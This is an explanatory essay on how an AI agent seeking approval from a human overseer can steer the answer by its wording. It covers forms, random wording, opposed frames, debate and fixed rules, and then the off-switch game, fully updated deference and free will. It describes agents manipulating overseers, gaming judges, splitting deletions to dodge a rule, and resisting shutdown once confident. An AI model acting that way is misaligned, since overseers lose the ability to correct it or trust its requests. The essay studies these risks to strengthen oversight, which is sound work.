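*Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids* notes that the guidelines require balance but give "little explanation and elaboration" of what it means or how to assess it. The review defines a balanced presentation as complete and unbiased in both content and format, so that people can process the information without bias. Anyone applying this definition still needs to know what an unbiased reading would be.

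Presenting two treatments equally can also mislead readers when the evidence is lopsided. Suppose 20 large trials show that one treatment works, while the only evidence for another is a study of 30 people. If each gets a paragraph and three advantages, readers may think that experts are divided. To prevent this, the standards require good evidence as well as balance. An early version required only up-to-date scientific evidence. *Basing information on comprehensive, critically appraised, and up-to-date syntheses* describes the later version, under which developers must use a summary of all the relevant research that also assesses its quality. An honest aid would report a clear benefit for the first treatment and a very uncertain one for the second. It would look one-sided because the evidence is, so counting the points on each side isn't enough to check an aid for balance.

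### Whether doctors may nudge patients

Ethicists disagree about whether a doctor may present information in a way chosen to lead patients towards the better treatment. Suppose a surgeon believes, with good reason, that surgery is best for a patient who is afraid of dying on the operating table. The surgeon could say that 90 out of 100 patients survive the operation and leave out the equivalent fact that 10 die. The patient remains free to refuse, and nothing she hears is false.

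Shlomo Cohen defends many nudges of this kind in *Nudging and Informed Consent* (2013). Doctors have duties to help their patients and to respect their choices, and these duties conflict when a patient seems likely to choose badly. Cohen argues that a nudge can sometimes satisfy both, because it makes the better choice more likely without taking any option away. He concedes that some nudges improperly exploit weaknesses in how people think.

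William Simkulet argues in *Nudging, informed consent and bullshit* (2018) that nudging is incompatible with informed consent, because consent requires the doctor to tell the truth about the options. A doctor who nudges chooses words for their effect on the patient, and so is not trying to convey the truth, even when each statement is true. Simkulet calls this "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth.

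The argument that some influence is unavoidable is a good reason not to treat the death rate as neutral. It is a weaker reason to give only the survival rate, because the surgeon could easily give both.

Cohen's argument also requires the doctor to know which treatment is better for the patient. That is plausible when the patient wants to live as long as possible and has misunderstood the risks. In the stroke example, the better treatment depends on how bad she thinks a stroke would be compared with a bleed. A doctor who nudged her before finding out could push her towards the wrong treatment, even while trying to act in the patient's interests, as Montgomery's doctor was.

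The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, allows them to recommend the option they think best, as long as they don't pressure the patient to accept it. A patient who hears "I would choose surgery, because you are more likely to be alive in five years" can ask about the other figures, or decide that the next few months matter more to her. If the surgeon instead conveys that opinion only by leaving out the death rate, she may not realise there is an opinion to question.

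## Ways to limit the agent's choice of question

A hospital can limit a surgeon's influence by giving patients a leaflet that someone else wrote. Similarly, a company can take some of the choices in a query away from its agent and give them to a person or system that doesn't gain from a particular answer.

### Forms written in advance

The company could require the agent to ask its question by filling in a form. For deletions, the form might have lines for the exact command, the number of records affected, the latest backup and the last time anyone read the data. It might offer three options: delete, keep, or copy elsewhere first. The agent could no longer choose between the words "remove" and "permanently delete", and it couldn't leave out the access log unnoticed. An ordinary program could fill in most of the lines from the company's records.

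*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems that let users set limits on what agents may do. Some offer a fixed list of options, such as "always", "once" and "never". Others accept formal rules or instructions in plain language. A fixed list restricts what users can express, while formal rules take time to learn.

With forms, the agent still has to classify the case. If the company has a one-line form for temporary data and a full form for customer data, the kind of data the agent takes the discount column to be determines which form it fills in. People find such judgements hard too. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) had three computer science students decide whether an agent should act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. All three agreed on only 79 of 156 short scenarios.

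Each form should also contain only one question, because a "yes" to a question with several parts leaves the agent to work out what the overseer agreed to. Pochampally gave the same reply to agents' questions, "Yes, go ahead with that action." Agents that had simply asked for permission went ahead 97.5% of the time, compared with 75.0% for those that had combined a request for permission with a request for information and 33.3% for those that had asked about timing.

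Forms work badly in unusual cases. For example, a form may have no line for a salesperson's promise that some customers would keep their discounts for life. A comment box would let the agent report the promise, but would also let it choose its own words again.

### Wording drawn at random

The company could instead approve several wordings and have a program pick one at random for each request. Suppose engineers approve 60% of deletions under one wording and 40% under another. An agent that always used the first wording would get 60 approvals per 100 requests. If the program picked the wording, the agent would get 50 on average, and chance differences in how often each wording came up would typically change this by about one approval.

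But at least 20 of every 100 answers would still depend on which wording was drawn. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong concedes that several partial remedies for manipulation can at best turn it from a goal-directed process into a "random walk". Random wording has the same limit, because the wording still influences answers, though no longer in a chosen direction.

Using a random draw to remove the direction of influence matters most when influence accumulates. Someone pushed 100 times in the same direction ends up 100 steps from where they started, but typically only about 10 if each push is randomly forward or back. This would help protect an overseer's values over several years, but it does little for an engineer who loses customer records because the draw happened to produce the word "remove".

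A random draw also works as an experiment. If approval rates differ between two wordings, the company learns that the wording matters, though not which answer is better. Randomising the order of the options may help when the overseer is an AI model. Pochampally found that balancing the order brought models' choices closer to the students' judgements, although the improvement was close to zero for one of the ten models.

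### Asking in opposed frames

The agent could also ask twice, with wordings that favor opposite decisions, and act only if the answers agree. It might ask "Shall I remove this unreferenced column?" and later, among other requests, "Shall I keep the discount records of 4,000 customers?" It would delete the column, which holds those records, only if the engineer said yes to the first question and no to the second. An engineer who says yes to everything would contradict herself, and the column would stay.

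Economists use a similar idea to infer what people prefer. In *Beyond revealed preference*, Bernheim and Rangel say that a person unambiguously chooses *x* over *y* if, roughly, they never choose *y* when *x* is available. This definition may leave two options unranked when people's choices vary with the frame. But the agent must either delete the column or not, so its designers have to decide how to treat inconsistent answers. They could count such answers as refusals when the action is irreversible.

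Suppose a company tries this with 200 proposed deletions. All the numbers are invented:

| The engineer's answers | Requests | Cases in which deletion would be a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Approves under both wordings | 90 | 1 |
| Approves only under the favourable wording | 50 | 20 |
| Approves only under the unfavourable wording | 10 | 4 |
| Refuses under both wordings | 50 | 45 |

The favourable wording alone would get 140 approvals, and the unfavourable wording alone would get 100. Of the 140 requests approved under the favourable wording, 50 would be refused under the unfavourable one. Another 10 requests would be approved only under the unfavourable wording, so the wording affects 60 decisions, although the totals differ by only 40.

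As in the earlier example, a correct deletion saves an hour. The value of the test depends on what a mistake costs:

| Rule | Deletions | Mistakes | Hours saved if a mistake costs 30 hours | Hours saved if a mistake costs 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable wording only | 140 | 21 | −511 | 98 |
| Unfavourable wording only | 100 | 5 | −55 | 90 |
| Both answers must agree | 90 | 1 | 59 | 88 |

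Requiring agreement is by far the best of the three rules when mistakes are serious, but the worst when they are minor, because it then blocks too many useful deletions. Asking twice also takes time. If the agent starts with the unfavourable wording and asks again only after an approval, it asks 100 extra questions. At ten minutes each, these take up about 17 of the 59 hours saved.

The consistent answers favour deletion by 90 to 50, but the company can't assume that the 60 inconsistent answers lean the same way. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows how to infer the preferences of people who choose consistently. Extending the result to everyone else requires knowing how people's preferences are related to their sensitivity to the frame.

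An engineer can still give the same wrong answer to both wordings. If both leave out the access log, she may approve the same harmful deletion twice. She may also recognise the second question and repeat her earlier decision to avoid contradicting herself. An agent can still steer her towards a refusal by making just one of the questions confusing. Neither of the two 2026 experiments on approval requests used this method, so its effect on real overseers is unknown.

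### A second system that writes or completes the query

Another option is to have a separate system write the query. If that system received the same score whether or not the engineer approved, it would have no incentive to slant the query. But if its only information about the case came from the agent, it would pass on the agent's omissions. It might also share the agent's blind spots if one developer had trained both systems in similar ways.

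The second system could instead read the agent's query and add what was missing. Tarsney thinks such "defensive systems" could work even against a more capable agent, because it is usually easier to lead people towards the conclusions they would reach on informed reflection than away from them, and because a truthful system has no lies to keep consistent. The company could also give the defensive system full information about the agent while telling the agent as little as possible about the defensive system. Tarsney admits that these advantages don't guarantee protection, since a dangerous agent might only need to succeed once or twice.

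Some evidence suggests that one independent comment can help. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one AI model solve programming or logic problems, a second criticise the solution, and a weaker model judge it. The critic improved the judge's decisions in three of five pairings, mostly by stopping it from accepting wrong solutions. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them. An engineer who relied on a critic in this way would be influenced by the critic instead of the agent.

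Warning people that an agent is trying to steer them is harder. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, labels greatly reduced a manipulative chatbot's effect on people's beliefs, but the labels were based on the chatbot's own plan, which included the tactic it was about to use. When the researchers had a model identify tactics from the text alone, its labels had little agreement with those of human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. A company may therefore be unable to produce warnings as accurate as those in the experiment. Participants in a 12-person pilot also found a permanent panel of warnings overwhelming and rarely used it.

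### Letting opposed systems argue

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to refute. One system would argue for deleting the discount column and the other for keeping it. If the first mentioned only the code search, the second would have a reason to bring up the access log.

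Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate and related methods with 507 people, who judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology. For comparison, some people dealt with a single AI adviser that argued for one assigned answer and took questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) made a similar comparison using claims about COVID-19. The table gives the share of correct judgements before and after:

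| Study | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |

Debate did better in both studies. But in the first study, the people who saw a debate started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of their improvement may have been a return to chance. Groups did better still, with debate raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% when Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes, weighted by confidence.

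AI judges were less reliable. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered a small Gemma model's from 72.3% to 47.5%. A company can't assume that a cheap model will judge debates well in place of an engineer.

Debaters can also choose words that sway the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a technique such as needless jargon, extra length or flawed logic. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. Only 30% of people correctly identified which side had used a technique. The researchers had selected debates in which the technique swayed at least one AI judge, so such techniques might have less effect in general.

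People in this study were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Each story kept the same speaking order throughout, so the gap may be due to some stories being harder than others. Still, a company could easily randomise the order.

Debate may be more useful while developers are training an agent. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model as the judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers, and its accuracy fell after an early peak. When they added a critic rewarded for persuading the judge to reject the answer, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy was slightly higher (74.7% compared with 72.6%). In early runs, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length.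 A limit of up to 150 words solved this but left less room for useful explanations.

In all these debates, someone else had set the question. Two systems arguing over whether to delete or keep the column might never suggest copying it first. Debates also take time to read. Carro and colleagues used six speeches of up to 100 words each, which is too much reading for a routine deletion but reasonable for one that could take 30 hours to repair.

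### Open records and questions back

An engineer who can open the access log herself depends less on the agent's summary. For AI-generated content in general, Tarsney proposes "extreme transparency", a record of the model that wrote the text, the prompt it received and its full unedited output. A company could attach the same information to each request, along with a list of the files the agent had opened.

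Letting the overseer question the agent may not be enough. People in Carro and colleagues' study could also question a single adviser, and their accuracy did not improve. The records may be more useful. Among the people in Liu and colleagues' study who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, though those who focused on physical evidence may just have been more careful readers.

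Few overseers have time to check the records behind every request, but occasional checks can still reveal a pattern. Suppose 10 of an agent's 200 requests are misleading, and the engineer gives each request a one in ten chance of a full check. The probability that she checks at least one of the misleading requests is

1 − 0.9^10 = 65%.

She would probably learn that something was wrong with the agent's requests, but most of the misleading ones would still get past her.

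### Fixed rules for when to ask

All these methods fail if the agent never asks. Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) found that leading coding agents could solve complex tasks when given all the information, but did badly when instructions were incomplete or ambiguous, because they were poor at judging when to ask for help. Training improved one model's judgement, including on kinds of task it had not trained on.

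Pochampally found that all ten models asked less often when they carried out a task than when they judged a proposed action. One model chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements but asked in only 4.2% of the tasks. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. When a written rule settled whether to ask, the three models tested this way got 97.3% to 100% of decisions right, though those cases were much clearer than many real ones.

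A company could therefore write a rule such as "ask before deleting anything that has no recent backup". It could also have an ordinary program block the deletion until an engineer approves, so the agent doesn't have to remember the rule. Twelve of the systems in Michael and Roesner's survey enforce their rules without relying on an AI model's judgement.

Rules can also control when requests are delivered and what evidence the agent gathers. If a program delivers requests at ten each morning, the agent can't save them for Friday afternoon. If the company fixes the list of tests in advance, the agent can't stop testing as soon as the results look favourable. But the rules need an exception for emergencies, and the agent may be the one that decides what counts as one. The agent could also avoid a rule about deleting more than 1,000 records by deleting the 4,000 discount codes in five batches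 of 800, unless the program kept a running total.

Strict rules produce many requests, and Michael and Roesner cite earlier research in which people overwhelmed by prompts granted too many permissions. They also examined five commercial agents in mid-2026, which often left users to choose between frequent approval requests and an automatic AI reviewer that they could barely see or control.

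## Whether the human still decides when the agent defers

Even a company that uses fixed forms, random wording and set delivery times leaves its agent some choice about how to ask. If the agent understands the engineer well enough, that may be all it needs to get the answer it wants. Call this the collapse argument:

1. The agent can predict the answer the engineer would give to each query it might send.
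2. At least two different answers are reachable.
3. The agent chooses its query according to the answers it predicts.
4. So by choosing a query, the agent chooses the answer, and the engineer only passes the agent's own judgement back to it.

The conclusion needs all three premises. If the agent can't predict the engineer well, it has only partial control over her answer. She approves 90% of "remove" requests and 40% of "permanently delete" requests, so by choosing the wording, the agent can get a yes 90% of the time or a no 60% of the time. That is a lot of influence, but her answer still depends partly on things the agent doesn't know, such as what a customer told her that morning.

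If only one answer is reachable, as when the agent asks to publish customers' home addresses, even perfect prediction gives it no control.

The argument also fails if the agent ignores its predictions and always sends the most accurate description it can write. The wording still affects the engineer's answer, but she isn't relaying the agent's opinion about the column, because the agent would have sent the same query even if it had held the opposite opinion.

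### The off-switch game

An agent that isn't sure which answer is right has a reason to want the engineer's own view. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how to calculate what that view is worth. In its model, a robot is considering an action that would be worth *U* to a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, but only she knows *U*. It can act at once, bypassing her off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, by telling her what it plans to do and waiting for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

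Suppose there is a 60% chance that deleting the discount column is worth 10 to the engineer and a 40% chance that it is worth −10.

| What the agent does | Expected value to the engineer |
|---|---|
| Deletes the column without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Defers to an engineer who knows whether the deletion is good | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
| Defers to an engineer who responds only to wording, and uses words she approves | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |

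Deferring to the informed engineer is worth 4 more than acting, because she stops every harmful deletion. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a human who always chooses correctly is never worse than the alternatives. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

The agent gains nothing by deferring if the human's approval depends only on how the question is worded, because a yes then gives it no information about the deletion. It also gains nothing by deferring to a human who presses the switch at random. In either case, deferring can't do better than acting or switching off, whichever is better.

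An agent of this kind therefore has a reason not to steer the engineer. If a plain query gets her informed answer and a slanted one always gets a yes, slanting the query lowers the expected value from 6 to 2. The agent gains only if the deletion is good for her, and a guaranteed yes doesn't tell it whether that is the case. The database agent in the earlier example gained by slanting its query because it scored points for approval.

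The agent's reason to defer weakens as it becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the deletion is good, deleting at once is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9, so a question isn't worth asking if its drawbacks outweigh that gain of 0.1. Designers can't fix this by making the agent doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent less sure than its evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss is larger when it has more options.

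The game also simplifies the query, because the human already knows what the action is worth and the robot only has to name the action. A real engineer may depend on the query to learn facts such as whether a backup exists, and an agent that wanted her informed answer would have to give her those facts first.

### Overseers who make mistakes

Suppose the engineer gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether the deletion is good or bad. If the agent thinks the deletion is good with probability *p*, where *p* is at least a half, then

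value of acting = 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10,

value of deferring = 10*p*(1 − ε) − 10(1 − *p*)ε = 10*p* − 10ε.

The agent expects to do better by deferring only if the engineer's chance of being wrong, ε, is lower than its own, 1 − *p*. At 60% confidence, it would defer to an engineer who was wrong less than 40% of the time, but at 95% confidence, the engineer would have to be wrong less than 5% of the time.

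Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch. For less extreme cases, they assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human allows an action worth *U* with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β)),

where a larger β means a more error-prone human. If β is 5, the engineer is wrong about the discount column 12% of the time, and deferring to her is worth 4.8. If the column mattered a tenth as much, she would be wrong 45% of the time. Deferring would then be worth 0.15, compared with 0.2 for acting, so the agent wouldn't ask.

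*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a stage in which the human signals her preferences and the robot uses the signal to estimate what she wants. The robot still never disables its switch if she is fully rational. If she isn't, it leaves the switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives a series of orders. The robot and the human want the same thing, but only the human knows what it is. The robot treats her orders as evidence of what she wants and does whatever seems best given its current estimate. Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot follows every order only if the human always gives the right one. Otherwise it serves her better by sometimes disobeying. In simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned more, until it followed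 only the orders that were best for her. Robots with more error-prone humans gained more from disobedience in the end, but took longer to learn.

This assumes that the robot has an accurate idea of what people might care about. When its model left out something that mattered to the human, the robot disobeyed too often. Suppose the database agent's model covers storage costs and deadlines but not privacy. If the engineer tells it to delete a small, useful table to protect customers' privacy, the agent may treat the order as a mistake because nothing in its model explains it. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

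An agent that isn't allowed to disobey could get the same result by steering its overseer's answer. If it is convinced that the engineer's "no" would be a mistake, it can word the question so that she says yes, and she may never learn that they disagreed. An open refusal is easier to correct. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) gives the example of a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to go when it isn't safe. The robot should refuse, but the paper also calls for a chain of command that lets users override a machine's objections.

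### An agent with nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the agent has a reason to defer only while the engineer knows something it doesn't. Once it has learned all it can from her, its own goals give it no reason to let her decide. MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI safety organisation, calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI guesses blue and starts work, and people rush to switch it off. If it could learn nothing more, it might let them, because any paperclips people made themselves would at least be the right colour. But it does better by asking what their favourite colour is. It learns that the answer is red, resists the shutdown and makes red paperclips. The AI wanted a true answer and got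 one, but the people who gave it had no say in whether the paperclips were made.

The database agent could reason in the same way. Deferring to an engineer who is wrong 12% of the time is worth 4.8. If the agent could read her old messages and the billing team's notes and learn for certain whether the deletion was good, deciding for itself would be worth 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, consult those sources and then make its own decision. Even the pessimistic agent defers less often as it learns.

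The engineer loses little by not making the final decision if the agent has correctly learned what she wants, since its decisions will suit her. But if the agent is confident and wrong, she needs to correct it and it sees no reason to let her. Its uncertainty about what she wants therefore protects her least in that case.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, told Astral Codex Ten that this criticism understates the progress in getting AI to search for human values. Someone who writes a correct algorithm for square roots, he argued, has made progress even before working out a particular root. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences should be much simpler than the preferences themselves, but replied that an agent with a faulty rule would still pursue the wrong goal and have no reason to accept a shutdown.

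An agent also learns nothing by asking the engineer if it can already predict the engineer's informed answer, just as it learns nothing if it can get whichever answer it likes. In either case, it will keep asking only if it has a reason other than gaining information.

### Whether a choice needs an uncaused will

If an agent can foresee everything the engineer will do, she may seem to have nothing left to decide. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes traces this impression to how people imagine free will. He argues that when something keeps surprising us, we treat the unpredictability as part of the thing itself. Other people surprise us, but we can often tell what they want, so we picture a self inside them whose wants have no earlier cause.

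We say that someone made a decision if we can trace it back to their self, which we think of as uncaused. If Bob lies about what a button does and somebody else presses it, we trace the press back to Bob. Explaining a person's wants also seems to take away some of their freedom, because it gives those wants a cause. Byrnes describes feeling a little "puppeteered" by the hormone that an empty stomach releases.

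People's wants have causes, including what other people say. Byrnes expects a capable agent to see those wants as the predictable result of people's biology, their circumstances and its own messages. Someone balancing a pile of rocks doesn't wonder how to let the rocks express themselves, and the agent might come to see people similarly. The better the agent could predict people, the less sense it would make to talk about leaving a choice to them.

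Byrnes considers whether an agent's mistaken, intuitive picture of people could be harmless. The moon seems to follow him at night, but he could still plot lunar trajectories for NASA. He would do it by relying on physics and ignoring how the moon looks. An agent planning what to tell people might likewise rely on its accurate model of them and ignore the intuitive picture that its objection to manipulation came from.

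Several commenters on the essay argue that a person can make their own choices without an uncaused self. One argues for compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if everything they do has a cause. This commenter quotes Byrnes's earlier writing, in which one can predict from the laws of physics that a person will think over their goals and then decide. On this view, the person's thinking is one of the causes of the decision, so the decision still depends on that thinking even when someone predicts it correctly.

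Another commenter turns to control theory, the study of systems that push some quantity towards a target. In its terms, we can say that a system is controlling for a result, and ask what made it do so, without assuming that anything is uncaused. Byrnes accepts that such definitions exist and overlap with much of what people mean by "wanting", but maintains that the everyday idea also includes something uncaused.

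Others separate plans from preferences. A driver who learns that an accident has closed the road will take a different route, but still wants to get home. On this view, an agent could be free to correct the engineer's predictions honestly, but would need her consent before trying to change what she cares about. The two can be hard to separate, since an intense story about how pigs suffer gives her information but could also change how much she cares about pigs.

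One commenter thinks people act most freely when their own psychology is the main explanation for what they do, rather than their surroundings or somebody else's scheming. Unpredictability doesn't seem to make a choice someone's own. The commenter points out that heat makes neurons behave slightly randomly, so there is always a small chance that a person will do something very different. This kind of randomness, in the commenter's words, "has the freedom, but not the will".

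One reply is more pessimistic than the essay. Its example is a translator who guides a bus full of strangers around Italy and can read all their minds. The country is so large and the trip so short that no single route is the one they truly want. The route would depend in large part on what the translator prefers and thinks the group values.

Compatibilists argue convincingly that "the engineer decided" can be true even if her decision had causes and the agent foresaw it. But Byrnes wants to know how to build an agent that cares whether she decided, and a better definition of deciding doesn't make an agent care.

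### Predicting an answer and producing it

A friend may know exactly what you will order in a restaurant without having any effect on your order. To find out who settled an answer, we can ask what would have changed it. Take two agents that predict the engineer perfectly, and suppose that both yes and no are reachable whatever she cares about:

| How the agent chooses its query | If the engineer had cared about different things | If the agent had preferred the other answer |
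|---|---|---|
| It always sends the most accurate description | Her answer could have changed | Her answer would have been the same |
| It sends whichever wording gets the answer it prefers | Her answer would have been the same | Her answer would have changed |

The two agents predict the answer equally well, but only the one that chooses its wording to get that answer causes it. Many real cases are mixed. In the earlier example with 100 engineers, an agent that foresaw every answer and slanted every query would have caused only the 40 approvals that depended on the slant.

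Carey and Everitt similarly test whether a human is in control by asking whether the agent would still obey if she changed her mind. They call an agent non-obstructive if, across a range of things she might have wanted instead, she would do at least as well with it running as with it shut down. They prove that an agent is non-obstructive for every change of mind that leaves her vigilant if and only if it obeys shutdown requests and ensures she is vigilant.

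An agent can work out what people want and act on it, yet fail this test. In one example, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It still shuts down whenever it should, because it has worked out what the user really wants. But if the user had simply wanted it to obey, the result would be worth −1, compared with 0 for shutting down.

These tests take as given what the engineer wants when the agent asks, so they would miss an agent that had already led her to prefer brief requests by sending her only brief ones.

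### Reasons to ask when the answer is predictable

An agent that can predict what the engineer will say may still not know what she knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knew exactly what its human valued might lack some fact about the world, and choose something the human knew would be disastrous. The agent can also ask in a way that makes the answer harder to predict. It may be sure she would approve removing "an unreferenced column", but if it asks her to find out from the billing team who has been reading the data, it can't know what she will report.

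Asking also tests the agent's predictions. Suppose it correctly predicts 95% of the engineer's informed answers. If it acted on its predictions in 1,000 cases, it would go against her wishes in about 50, and nobody would know which. If it asked her about 100 of those cases, chosen at random, she would probably correct about five mistakes and learn what kind they were. This works only if the agent doesn't steer her, because an agent that worded each query to get the answer it had predicted would seem to be right every time.

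Her power to refuse matters even if she seldom uses it, because the agent can't do anything she would reject under every permitted wording of the question. She can also put off her answer until she knows more, as long as the agent leaves the column alone until she answers.

Asking can also help settle who is responsible. Carey and Everitt expect that if AI is easier to control, it will be easier to hold its designers and users accountable for what it does. But the engineer's approval is weak evidence that she is to blame if the agent steered her. As Byrnes points out, someone who tricks another person into robbing a bank is at least partly responsible for the robbery. If the agent got approval by leaving out the access log, the company that built and rewarded it shares the blame with the engineer. To find out whether this happened, investigators would need a record of the agent's question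 as well as her answer.

Some decisions also belong to a person even if everyone knows what she will decide. A surgeon who is certain that a patient will agree to an operation still has to ask, because correctly predicting consent doesn't give the surgeon permission to operate. Doctors rely on such predictions in emergencies when a patient is unconscious, but only because they can't ask.

In the off-switch game, asking has value only through its effect on what happens next, so the game leaves out any value the engineer places on making the decision herself. Suppose the agent is certain that the deletion is worth 10, and the engineer values making the decision at 1 and the inconvenience of answering at −0.2. Asking is then worth 10 + 1 − 0.2 = 10.8, compared with 10 for acting at once. An agent that had correctly learned everything she wanted would therefore keep asking even though it knew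 the answer, but an agent that had missed this preference would stop. It is safer to make asking a fixed rule than to rely on the agent to work out that she wants to be asked.

The overseer doesn't have to exercise her right to decide every time. She might tell the agent to delete temporary files whenever it is sure she would agree. The agent would then be acting on its predictions with her permission, which she could withdraw. She would have less control over an agent that asked her about every file but worded its questions to steer her answers.
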